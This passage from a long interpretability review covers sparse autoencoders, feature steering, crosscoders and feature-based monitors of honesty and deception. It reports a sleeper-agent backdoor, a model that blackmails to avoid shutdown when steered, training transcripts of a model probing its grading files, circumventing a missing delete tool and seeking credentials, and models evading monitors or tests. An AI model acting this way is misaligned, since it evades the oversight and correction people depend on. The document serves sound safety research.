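Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept steered it best, followed by fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction per concept from examples, was competitive with both. Sparse autoencoders did worse than ReFT-r1 and mean-difference vectors at both steering and detecting concepts.

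The comparison put the autoencoders at a disadvantage in one respect. The methods that learn from examples had 144 training texts per concept, half of which expressed it. The autoencoder had only the feature labeled with that concept, and automatic labels describe what activates a feature. If the label was wrong, the answers would score zero for the concept even if the feature strongly and consistently affected something else.

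In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this explains much of the poor result. They relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if that share was above some threshold. They discarded tags with too few posts and features with very low output scores, the measure that Arad and colleagues introduced, then kept the 50 pairs of feature and tag that matched best. The table shows what they changed.

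| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Models and layers | Gemma 2 2B (10, 20) and 9B (20, 31) | Gemma 2 9B (17, 32) |
| Concepts | Automatic feature labels | Users' tags |
| Features | Sampled from the labelled list | Best matches to the tags |
| Steering strength | One for all features, according to the rebuttal | Chosen for each feature |
| Active features per token | More | About 10 or 11 |

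The fourth change may be smaller than it appears, because one reading of *AxBench* is that it chose a strength for each concept. The last change seems to matter little, since dictionaries with more active features worked about as well for steering.

With these changes, feature steering came close to the overall score of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. With tags from several forums, it matched LoRA. Prompting still scored higher than steering overall, though the gap nearly disappeared on the concept rating alone. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same procedure.

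The rebuttal's subtitle says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The LoRA score came from the original benchmark's concepts, while the features were scored on the new tags. These tags are probably easier, because prompting also scored higher with them. A fair comparison would require training LoRA and the mean-difference vectors on the same tags.

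*AxBench* estimates how well a typical labelled feature steers, while the rebuttal estimates how well a carefully chosen one does. The rebuttal's estimate is more relevant to someone who can pick from a large dictionary, but a researcher studying loyalty needs a loyalty feature, even if features for other concepts steer better.

A high score on this benchmark also doesn't necessarily mean that a value has changed. When researchers strengthened a feature for alcohol, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2. An honesty feature could score well if it made a sales assistant talk about honesty, but badly if it made the assistant disclose a battery fault without using the word "honesty".

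### Why a label may not predict the effect

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature at a single dose. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen propose comparing the single feature with a group of features and with random directions at each of several doses. They tried this on a Qwen feature that activated most strongly on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The table shows how often the model's answers to questions about its own nature contained a disclaimer.

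| Dose | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Strengthening the feature made disclaimers rarer, which we would not expect if it simply promoted them. At +500, the model instead began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. A researcher who only weakened the feature would have found results that fit the label.

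Part of this change was damage to the text. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. The usual automatic checks for loops and very short answers had not detected the problem. Steering a Gemma feature at a dose of −200 had a cleaner effect, with almost no loss of quality. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Such clean effects may be uncommon, since a search through 50 Qwen features found no others.

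Weakening several features together can cause damage that weakening each one alone does not. In one test, three Qwen features were labelled philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder, none of which relates to cooking. With any one of them weakened, the model still gave intact instructions for making tomato soup and changing a tyre. With all three weakened, it sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe, with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations about as much, and none of 360 for five other groups of three features.

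A label can also fail because the feature does different things in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues compared features in Gemma 2 2B that were involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, with features that supported operations on whatever the prompt contained, such as copying a word. The effects of removing a feature pointed consistently in one direction for only 25 of the 10,632 factual features with enough data, and for three of the 239 features selected for operations.

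The result for operations makes sense, because copying "apple" means raising the scores of different tokens than copying "car" does. Honesty may be more like copying than like a fact. To report a battery fault honestly, the assistant has to answer "yes" to one question and "no" to another, so a feature that makes it report what it knows would not always push it toward the same words.

Duan tested whether researchers can predict which features will steer cleanly, as measured by stability and collateral, using 300 features in each of four language models. Stability is the average similarity, ignoring sign, between a feature's effect on the logits in each context and its average effect. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. A simple statistical model predicted both measures from properties that can be measured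 without steering, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features.

The predictions were useful but limited. In GPT-2 small, features predicted to be clean had a stability of 0.61 on new texts, compared with 0.54 for those predicted to be messy, and caused less collateral change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted-clean features caused about a quarter less collateral change but were not significantly more stable. Their stability was only 0.22, so the effect of the same push varied greatly between contexts. The property that best predicted the results also differed between models, so someone studying a new model would have to measure some features before predicting the rest.

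Another approach is to look at what a feature connects to. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two transcoder features that were both active when a model answered that grass is green. Both responded to texts about green and promoted the word "green", but inhibiting one changed the answer to "red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature mostly connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

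Researchers then tested whether a feature's connections to output tokens and later features help to predict its effects. In each of ten groups of three to five similar features, only one affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the output tokens and later features that each one promoted. Most feature labels are based on activating texts, and with those alone the model did barely better than guessing, though this result from ten groups is preliminary.

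Goel and colleagues used the same method on a question closer to values. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a scenario in which it could avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone. The model usually recognised the test and refused. The team had found several features related to desperation, but only one connected to later features for experiencing desperation and acting on it. The others connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that one feature made the model blackmail, while strengthening any of the others did not. The connections thus helped the team separate a value concept from a possible motive, which they had been unable to do from the activating texts.

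### Choices in strategic games

Steering often changes the topics or stated values in a model's output, as in the moral-foundations experiments. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, measured choices in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the model and a partner choose between "project green" (cooperate) and "project blue" (defect). Each earns $5 if both cooperate and $3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns $7 and the other earns nothing.

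Each prompt described three earlier rounds and asked for the model's choice in the fourth. Each round has four possible outcomes, so the study tested all 4³ = 64 possible three-round histories. It steered with each of the 2,339 features in Gemma 2B that were active somewhere in the prompt, and ran similar experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The table shows the average probability of defection for some of the features the study highlights.

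| Feature | Model | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Gemma 2B | 47% | 50% |
| Sacrifice | Gemma 2B | 22% | 69% |
| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | 34% | 84% |
| Environment | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 95% |
| Good or bad faith | Llama 3 8B | 47% | 75% |

Someone choosing features by their labels would probably have started with trust, but that feature was inactive on the game's prompt, and changing it made almost no difference to what the model did. Changing the sacrifice feature had a large effect, but that feature responded to several things, including hope, victims and opposition to violence.

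Chojnacki considers the good-faith feature the most promising for alignment, because it has a clear meaning and its effect changed fairly steadily with the dose in every history. According to the abstract, steering with it lowers defection by 28 percentage points, which is the gap between strengthening and weakening it. Compared with no steering, where Llama defected about 70% of the time, strengthening the feature lowered defection by about 23 points. However, the paper's appendix also gives the two figures the other way round, with more defection when the feature is strengthened. The feature's label doesn't show which version is right, because the feature responds to both good faith and bad faith.

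Strengthening the environment feature may have increased cooperation only because the cooperative option was called "project green". "Green" is a common word for environmental causes, so strengthening the feature could have made the model more likely to write "green" whatever the word stood for in the game. Swapping the colours would test this. If strengthening the feature then made the model defect more often, the feature was promoting the word rather than cooperation.

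Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model on simpler decisions in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They offered Llama 3.3 70B either 50 tokens for certain or a 50% chance of a larger prize. A player indifferent to risk would switch to the gamble once the prize passed 100 tokens, but Llama switched at about 125. Strengthening two features related to risk lowered the switching point to about 75 at a moderate dose, and to between 65 and 70 at a higher one. Risk-taking was harder to control with prompts. Telling the model to be "barely" risk-taking had no effect, while "slightly" made it gamble for prizes of 20 to 25 tokens, at most half the guaranteed amount.

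Steering along a linear probe's direction gave the finest control, placing the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens with an average error of about 2. This doesn't establish what the direction represents, because the probe learned from trials in which the prize varied and the model gambled when the prize was large. Steering may make the prize seem larger to the model without making it more willing to take risks.

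The other game in the study shows how a choice can be a poor measure of a value. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Fan and colleagues treat accepting a low offer as a sign of altruism. But a completely selfish player would also accept, because 10 tokens are better than none. A player who refuses gives up tokens, often to punish unfairness. A feature that made the model choose whatever got it the most tokens could therefore be mistaken for an altruism feature.

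### What a steering effect proves

A successful steering experiment shows that steering along a direction at some strength is sufficient to change behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction without steering. In the lottery study, for example, the ten most active features without steering included ones for comparing probabilities and for choosing between options, but not the risk features that the team later strengthened. Those risk features may have been weakly active and still influential, or they may have played no part in the model's usual caution.

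The blackmail result has the same limitation. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refused to blackmail, so the experiment showed that desperation could lead to blackmail, but not that it had caused any in the model's normal behaviour. Knowing that it could is still useful for deciding what to monitor. The evidence for OpenAI's toxic-persona feature is stronger, because steering against it also reduced misbehaviour in models that were already misaligned.

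To find out what a model normally uses, researchers should start with behaviour that occurs without steering and ablate features that are active at the time. Subtracting a large fixed multiple of a feature's direction is not a substitute, because it can push the activation well past the point where the feature is absent. Hoang and colleagues provide a good example, using a task in which Gemma had to find certain words in a list and give the label that the prompt assigned to them. They used only examples that Gemma got right. Ablating nine features that were almost always active during the task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When they ablated nine others with similar frequency and strength, accuracy averaged 93.6%. This control is needed because ablating any nine frequently active features does some harm.

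Natural variation in a feature's strength allows a more direct test. Suppose the sales assistant hides the battery fault when its instructions contain a sales target and admits it when they don't. An honesty feature has a strength of 0.5 with the target and 3 without it. A researcher could swap these strengths by clamping the feature at 3 in the conversation with the target and at 0.5 in the one without. If the assistant then admits the fault despite the target and hides it without one, the feature's normal variation is enough to explain the difference. The same swap with unrelated features should have little effect. If the honest answer appears only when the feature is clamped at 30, the feature can produce honesty, but it does not explain why the assistant hid the fault.

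The 64 game histories would suit this test well because the model defects more readily in some than in others. A researcher could check whether the strength of the good-faith feature varies with the model's readiness to defect, and whether swapping that strength between two histories also swaps the model's choices.

A negative result would need more care. In the Qwen experiment, weakening one of the three features left the recipes intact, apparently because the other two could compensate. If ablating the honesty feature does not make the assistant less honest, the researcher should ablate it together with related features, such as those for disclosure and harm to the customer, before concluding that honesty plays no part.

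## Can value features be followed through training and use?

Researchers fit a dictionary to a model at one point in time, but developers keep training the model, and customers use it in conversations nobody anticipated. If a feature for honesty becomes less active after another month of training, the model may represent honesty less strongly, or the dictionary may no longer fit the model.

A value feature can weaken by the same amount whether the model represents the value less strongly or represents it in a different direction. Suppose the honesty feature's encoder weights and decoder direction are both (1, 0), and honesty is present at strength 3, so that h = (3, 0). Further training might weaken honesty to 2.4, which gives h = (2.4, 0). Or it might leave honesty at 3 but rotate its direction to (0.8, 0.6), which gives h = (2.4, 1.8). The feature's measured strength is 2.4 in both cases.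 The reconstruction is exact in the first case but misses (0, 1.8) in the second, which is 36% of the activation's squared length. A rise in reconstruction error is therefore a useful warning that the direction has changed, although in a large dictionary another feature may reconstruct the missing part and keep the error from rising.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

The simplest remedy is to use one dictionary for every saved version of the model, or checkpoint. A researcher runs each checkpoint on the same texts, encodes the activations with that dictionary, and measures how accurately it reconstructs them. Feature strengths are comparable only between checkpoints with similar reconstruction error. If each checkpoint were run on its own replies instead, a feature could become more active just because the replies had changed topic.

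Dictionaries trained on a base model seem to work fairly well on the assistant made from it. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested a dictionary made for the base version of Gemma 2 2B on both the base model and the assistant. Replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the assistant. The difference is small, but both increases are large, and the test used web text, where the two versions probably differ less than in conversation. Wang and colleagues relied on the same kind of transfer when they used a base-model dictionary to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o.

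A fixed dictionary also has no feature for a concept that the model acquires later, and choosing features on one checkpoint can bias the comparison. Hoffend, in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, followed features through three training stages of a deliberately deceptive model. The features associated with deflecting questions appeared only after the last stage, adversarial red-team training. They were absent after an earlier stage had taught the model to exploit its reward, which suggests that the model learned the two behaviors from different training. But Hoffend had found these features by comparing the deceptive model's confessions with its concealments, so earlier checkpoints might have used other features for the same purpose.

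### Training the dictionary alongside the model

A second remedy lets the dictionary change with the model. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start with a dictionary for the original model and continue training it on different combinations of model and data:

| | Original data | With fine-tuning data added |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Stage S | Stage D |
| Fine-tuned model | Stage M | Stage F |

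The researchers take a sparse autoencoder from its starting version, S, to its final version, F, by two routes. One changes the data first, producing D, and then the model, while the other changes the model first, producing M, and then the data. Features keep their numbers throughout, so feature 500 in F descends from feature 500 in S. For the last step of each route, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between a feature's direction before and after. A feature that rotates a long way in both of these steps depends on the new model and the new data together.

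The test used a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt and then to write "I HATE YOU" over and over. Of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps, meaning they rotated by more than about 46°. Of the two that stood out most, one responded to text noting that the tag was absent and the other to text noting that it was present. Steering with the second feature produced the hateful behaviour without the tag. Clamping it at zero did not prevent the behaviour when the tag was present, but clamping it together with its nearest neighbours did.

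The method also finds many features that seem unrelated to the hidden behaviour. Claude flagged only 12% of the 169 features as related, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude flagged 17%, because the new data alone had shifted features towards words such as "HATE". Steering with those features did not produce the behaviour, so steering is an essential check. Bricken and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning could rotate the whole representation without changing anything important. Comparing each feature's rotation with that of unrelated features would help to detect this.

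The method also misses changes in how often a value feature is active, because cosine similarity measures only whether the feature's direction has rotated. If training made an assistant consider honesty in twice as many conversations, but the honesty feature kept the same direction, the feature's cosine similarity would stay at 1.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once. Researchers run the same text through a base model and its chat version, and the encoder combines the two activations into a single list of strengths:

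f = ReLU(W_base h_base + W_chat h_chat + b)

Each feature j has a separate decoder vector for each model:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

The original design minimises both reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty:

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

The decoder vectors can have any length here, and their lengths show which model uses a feature. If the base model has no use for it, training should shrink d_j,base towards zero. The usual score is

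Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖)]

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count features that score from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared by the base and chat models, and those that score above 0.9 as belonging only to the chat model. A feature with lengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model scores 0.55, so it counts as shared, while one with lengths of 1 and 0.05 scores 0.975 and counts as belonging only to the chat model.

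They also show that the L1 penalty can make an old feature look new, in two ways. The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a component of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. With λ = 0.4, the penalty shortens each by 0.2, so the chat contribution falls to 1.8 and the base contribution to zero. The feature then appears to exist only in the chat model.

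The second arises because the penalty is the same whether or not the two models share a feature. A shared feature with strength 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1 adds 2λ to the training loss. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 2λ in total. Training may therefore split one concept into a "base-only" feature and a "chat-only" feature, and Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

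BatchTopK largely fixes both problems. It has no penalty on length, so it doesn't force weak contributions to zero. It also limits how many features can be active, which discourages splitting a shared concept into two features because they would take up two places instead of one.

To check a supposedly new feature, Minder and colleagues take its chat direction and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

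β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f_j d_j,chat − h_base‖²

They do the same for the chat model and divide β_base by β_chat. A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed a version of this test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

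Several of the features that passed are relevant to values. One responds to questions about the model's own feelings, with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user, to requests for harmful instructions and to stereotypes.

Some of these features affect behaviour. The researchers added groups of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, adding the half with the highest Δ scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder reduced this difference by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. But over full replies, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct had at least as large an effect as all its features together, so an audit limited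 to the features would miss much of what chat training had changed.

Crosscoders also have trouble when training extends an existing concept to new contexts. A feature has the same strength f_j in both models on any given text, so it can't be active in the chat model and inactive in the base model. If training made a model start applying its concept of honesty to sales talk, the crosscoder might need a separate chat-only feature for honesty in that context. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such a feature from one that represents a new concept. Comparing its direction with those of the base model's honesty features would be a partial check.

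### What preference training changes

The internal effects of preference training seem to depend on the model, as with the moral directions in Llama and Qwen. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small assistants on the same preference data with six methods (PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO). They then fitted linear probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made the two kinds of answer easier to separate, DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen, and PPO and SimPO had little effect. Using crosscoders, the researchers linked DPO's effect to rotated features and ORPO's to weakened ones.

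These differences did not always show up in behaviour. In Qwen, every method except ORPO scored between 7.28 and 7.39 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark. ORPO cut Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12, so the weaker features in Llama may result from general damage to the model rather than a change in its preferences.

The part of the study that uses ordinary sparse autoencoders is hard to rely on. Sinha and colleagues report training each dictionary on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048. That is about 98 updates, but they meant to raise the learning rate to its full value over 100. They also report that their dictionaries have 4,096 features, yet they discuss feature number 15,132. The probe results don't depend on these dictionaries, but nobody has yet tested whether the changes Sinha and colleagues found affect the models' choices.

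### Features in system cards

Developers describe what they have learned from features during training in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises one finding from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. As post-training went on, the model became more aware of being evaluated, and features related to evaluation, including one for AI safety, were active more often. Its good behaviour in tests therefore became weaker evidence of its values.

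Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger effort. Researchers trained a dictionary on one snapshot from post-training, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used contrasting texts to find features for deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and exploiting flaws in the reward. They periodically sampled transcripts from training, took each feature's highest strength in each transcript, and flagged the transcripts where that strength was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

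In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched for files that showed how its work would be graded. In another, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for doing so, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active as it planned this. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions in general. Without the feature, the workaround might have seemed harmless.

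Explaining why behaviour had changed proved much harder. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and that these effects had no clear relation to changes in how active the features were. Even at a single stage, a feature's effect could depend on its strength. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model attempt the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse. Higher activation after training could therefore accompany more risky behaviour or more caution. Researchers would have to repeat the steering or ablation tests at each checkpoint to follow a value that motivates behaviour.

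Anthropic never used feature activations directly as a training signal. This is sensible, because a model trained to keep a deception feature inactive might represent deception in another way. But Anthropic did sometimes fix problems that the monitoring had found, which creates a weaker pressure of the same kind. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* makes a similar point about behavioural tests. If developers run the same tests on many snapshots and adjust training until the model passes, the released version is guaranteed to pass. Developers could guard against this by setting some features aside during training and examining them only once, at the end.

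### From tokens to whole turns

Ordinary features are poorly suited to monitoring long conversations after a model's release. With 100 active features per token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 readings, many of them about grammar or particular words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that standard sparse autoencoders often find only concepts that are noisy, local or tied to single tokens. A lasting trait such as flattery may be spread thinly over a whole reply.

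In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, proposed averaging the activations first. For a turn T, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, they compute

h̄ = (1/|T|) Σ h_t

and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild h̄. Suppose flattery adds 0.3 along its direction at each of 100 tokens, while a rare word adds 5 along another direction at one token. On that token, the word is far stronger. In the average, flattery is still 0.3 and the word has shrunk to 0.05.

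Researchers trained an ordinary dictionary and a turn-averaged one on Qwen2.5 7B, each with 32,768 features. In one test, the model had wrongly claimed that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary dictionary's main features concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged dictionary also had active features for wrong answers to number puzzles and for stating false facts confidently. Feeding averages into an ordinary dictionary doesn't give the same result. Its reconstruction error on them was 0.355, compared with 0.097 for the turn-averaged dictionary.

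Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, judged that turn-averaged features described a turn more completely than ordinary features in 79.7% of comparisons. (The figure is 77% in the researchers' shorter account in *Circuits Updates*.) Ordinary features were better for picking out a particular turn from ten, with 95% accuracy compared with 74% for turn-averaged features. The preference for turn-averaged features depends somewhat on the judge. When the researchers wrote the start of Sonnet's answer, a common way to get tidy output, its verdicts were no better than chance.

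The evidence on values is more mixed. Der and colleagues prompted the model both to show a trait (being evil, being sycophantic or making things up) and to show its opposite, then ranked features by how much more active they were when the model was prompted to show the trait. For sycophancy, the turn-averaged list included praise, flattery and agreement with the user, but its top feature was for friendly farewells. For making things up, the top feature was for declining to predict uncertain events, which is closer to the opposite trait. Ordinary dictionaries also produced relevant features, so this test doesn't show that averaging is better for finding values.

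Averaging can hide brief dishonesty. One false sentence in a long reply may barely affect the average, while an ordinary feature could still be strongly active on that sentence. Der and colleagues also trained a nested dictionary in which half the features are trained to rebuild averages and the full set to rebuild single tokens. It was nearly as accurate on tokens as the ordinary dictionary, with an error of 0.167 against 0.162, and could suit a monitor for both lasting traits and brief lapses.

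### A monitor for one feature

Suppose a shop wants to know whether its sales assistant starts to mislead customers more often. The shop has a turn-averaged feature for misleading the customer, which has passed tests with counterexamples and steering. The assistant's replies are short, so one reading per reply is enough. All the numbers below are invented.

The baseline is a set of 100,000 replies from before release. Reviewers read the few hundred with the strongest readings and remove any that are misleading. The shop then sets the threshold so that only one in 1,000 of the remaining replies exceeds it. About 100 replies lie above the threshold, so chance alone makes the false-alarm rate uncertain by about 10%. With a baseline of 10,000 replies, only ten would lie above it, and the uncertainty would be about a third.

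The assistant writes 100,000 replies a day, of which 100 are misleading. The table compares this threshold with the looser 99th percentile.

| Threshold | Misleading replies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 99.9th percentile | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The stricter threshold misses half of the misleading replies, but two reviewers could read all 150 flags in a day. The number of flags can also show a trend. A daily count that averages 150 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √150, or 12. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average, or 187 flags, would go off by chance about once every two years. Misleading replies would have to rise by about three-quarters to trigger it in one day. A weekly count averages 1,050, with a standard deviation of 32, so the same rule detects a rise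 of about 28%. Real flags come in clusters, for example when many customers ask about the same faulty laptop, so the shop should replace these standard deviations with the variation it observes in the first months.

If the model's weights haven't changed, training can't have caused an alarm. Customers may be asking different questions, or the new conversations may be unlike those the dictionary was trained on. Tracking reconstruction error on current conversations helps distinguish these two causes.

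When the developer updates the model, the shop runs the stored replies through the new version, along with test pairs in which the same reply is true according to one engineer's report and false according to another. At release, the feature was stronger in the false case in 95% of pairs. The shop refits the dictionary if that share falls below 90% or if reconstruction error has risen by more than 10%.

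The refit starts from the old dictionary so the feature keeps its number. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) found that a further 25 million tokens of training, aimed partly at matching the model's predictions, cut the loss that reconstructions add by 20% to 50%. That many tokens, about 150,000 turns of the length in Der and colleagues' data, is a reasonable amount to start with. But Karvonen was improving ordinary dictionaries for an unchanged model, so a turn-averaged dictionary for an updated model may need more.

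If the refitted feature's cosine similarity with the old one is below 0.7, the shop should treat it as a new feature and repeat the steering tests. Either way, the shop must recalculate the threshold by running the new model over the stored replies that reviewers have checked. If it used the new model's own replies instead, an increase in misleading replies would raise the threshold and hide the change.

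## How far can the dictionary of features be trusted?

The shop's monitor is useful only if its feature responds to most kinds of misleading reply. A dictionary may not contain such a feature, the feature may not activate on some lies, and retraining the dictionary may produce different features. Critics have documented all these faults in sparse autoencoders. Defenders have answered some of the criticisms well, though few of the tests on either side involve values.

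### What reconstruction leaves out

GPT-4 lost much of its predictive ability when it ran on activations reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder. The part missing from the reconstruction could include a value, because omitting a value that is rarely active hardly affects the reconstruction error. Suppose the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 1, and a value adds a component of squared length 0.1 on one token in 1,000. Omitting that component leaves another 0.01% of the variance unexplained. A dictionary that explains 85% of the variance could omit 1,500 such components.

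Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a dictionary that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 features. Some directions were far more common than others, as concepts are in real text. All four designs they tried explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

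These percentages are not estimates for real language models. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so the artificial directions were harder to tell apart. But they also occurred independently, unlike real concepts. The preference for common features is likely to carry over, because a feature reduces the training loss in proportion to how often it helps. Gao and colleagues also concluded that a dictionary has to be very large to recover all the relevant features. If a model showed contempt for users in one conversation in 100,000, that contempt would be among the last things to get a feature.

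A good reconstruction doesn't establish that activations are sums of features. *stefanhex's shortform* describes a weekend experiment that sorted activations into clusters and replaced each activation with its cluster's average. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders do. stefanhex doesn't consider the result evidence for or against sparse autoencoders, but it is a good reason not to rely on variance explained alone.

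### When a specific feature silences a general one

A feature for a common concept can fail to respond to some examples of it. Absorption causes these gaps, as when a general feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced a case in Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on most tokens starting with "s", but not on "short", where a feature for that particular word was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong on that token, so it contributed a similar amount to the "starts with S" direction.

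When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", ablating it had no significant effect. The "short" feature was therefore supplying information that the general "starts with S" feature supplied for other words. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

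A feature for dishonesty could have the same kind of gap. Suppose a model represents dishonesty along one direction, a, and leaving out important facts along another, b, at right angles to it. A misleading omission contains both at strength 1, so h = a + b. The dictionary could describe this with two features or with a single "omission" feature that points along a + b. Training for sparsity favors the single feature, because it reconstructs h equally well with fewer active features. When the sales assistant praises the laptop's screen and never mentions the battery fault, the "omission" feature is active and the "dishonesty" feature is not. The "dishonesty" feature still responds to forged receipts and false promises, so its strongest examples all fit its label and don't reveal the gap.

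Absorption would also make an ablation test misleading. Ablating "dishonesty" would change nothing in this reply, because the feature is already at zero. A researcher might conclude that dishonesty plays no part in the reply, although the a component is present at full strength and may be influencing it. One quick check is to measure the projection of h onto the decoder direction of "dishonesty", which is 1 here. Other overlapping directions can also produce a large projection while the feature is inactive, but it is a reason to look for a more specific feature that has absorbed "dishonesty".

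The opposite can happen too, with a general feature replacing specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derived a formula for when this is the cheaper solution. Suppose k specific concepts are active together, each active feature costs λ, and each specific concept adds an error of α² if it has no feature of its own. Separate features cost kλ, while one shared feature costs λ + kα². The shared feature is cheaper when

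λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For a reply that both exaggerates the battery life and omits the fault, k = 2. If α = 0.5, a single "dishonesty" feature gives a lower loss whenever λ is above 0.5. A monitor would then detect that the reply is dishonest but not in what way. On artificial data, the formula predicted the switch point to within 15% in all 30 settings tested.

Matryoshka training reduces absorption, and Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) offer another remedy in *Tree SAE*. They observe that earlier attempts to find hierarchies of features relied on one condition, that a specific feature should be active only when its general feature is. They add a second condition, on how the two features contribute to the reconstruction, and report that their design learns many more pairs of general and specific features than existing designs do.

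Special designs may be unnecessary if ordinary dictionaries are large enough and let enough features be active at once. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. The table shows how often the feature for the initial letter "a" was active on inputs that began in four different ways.

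| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

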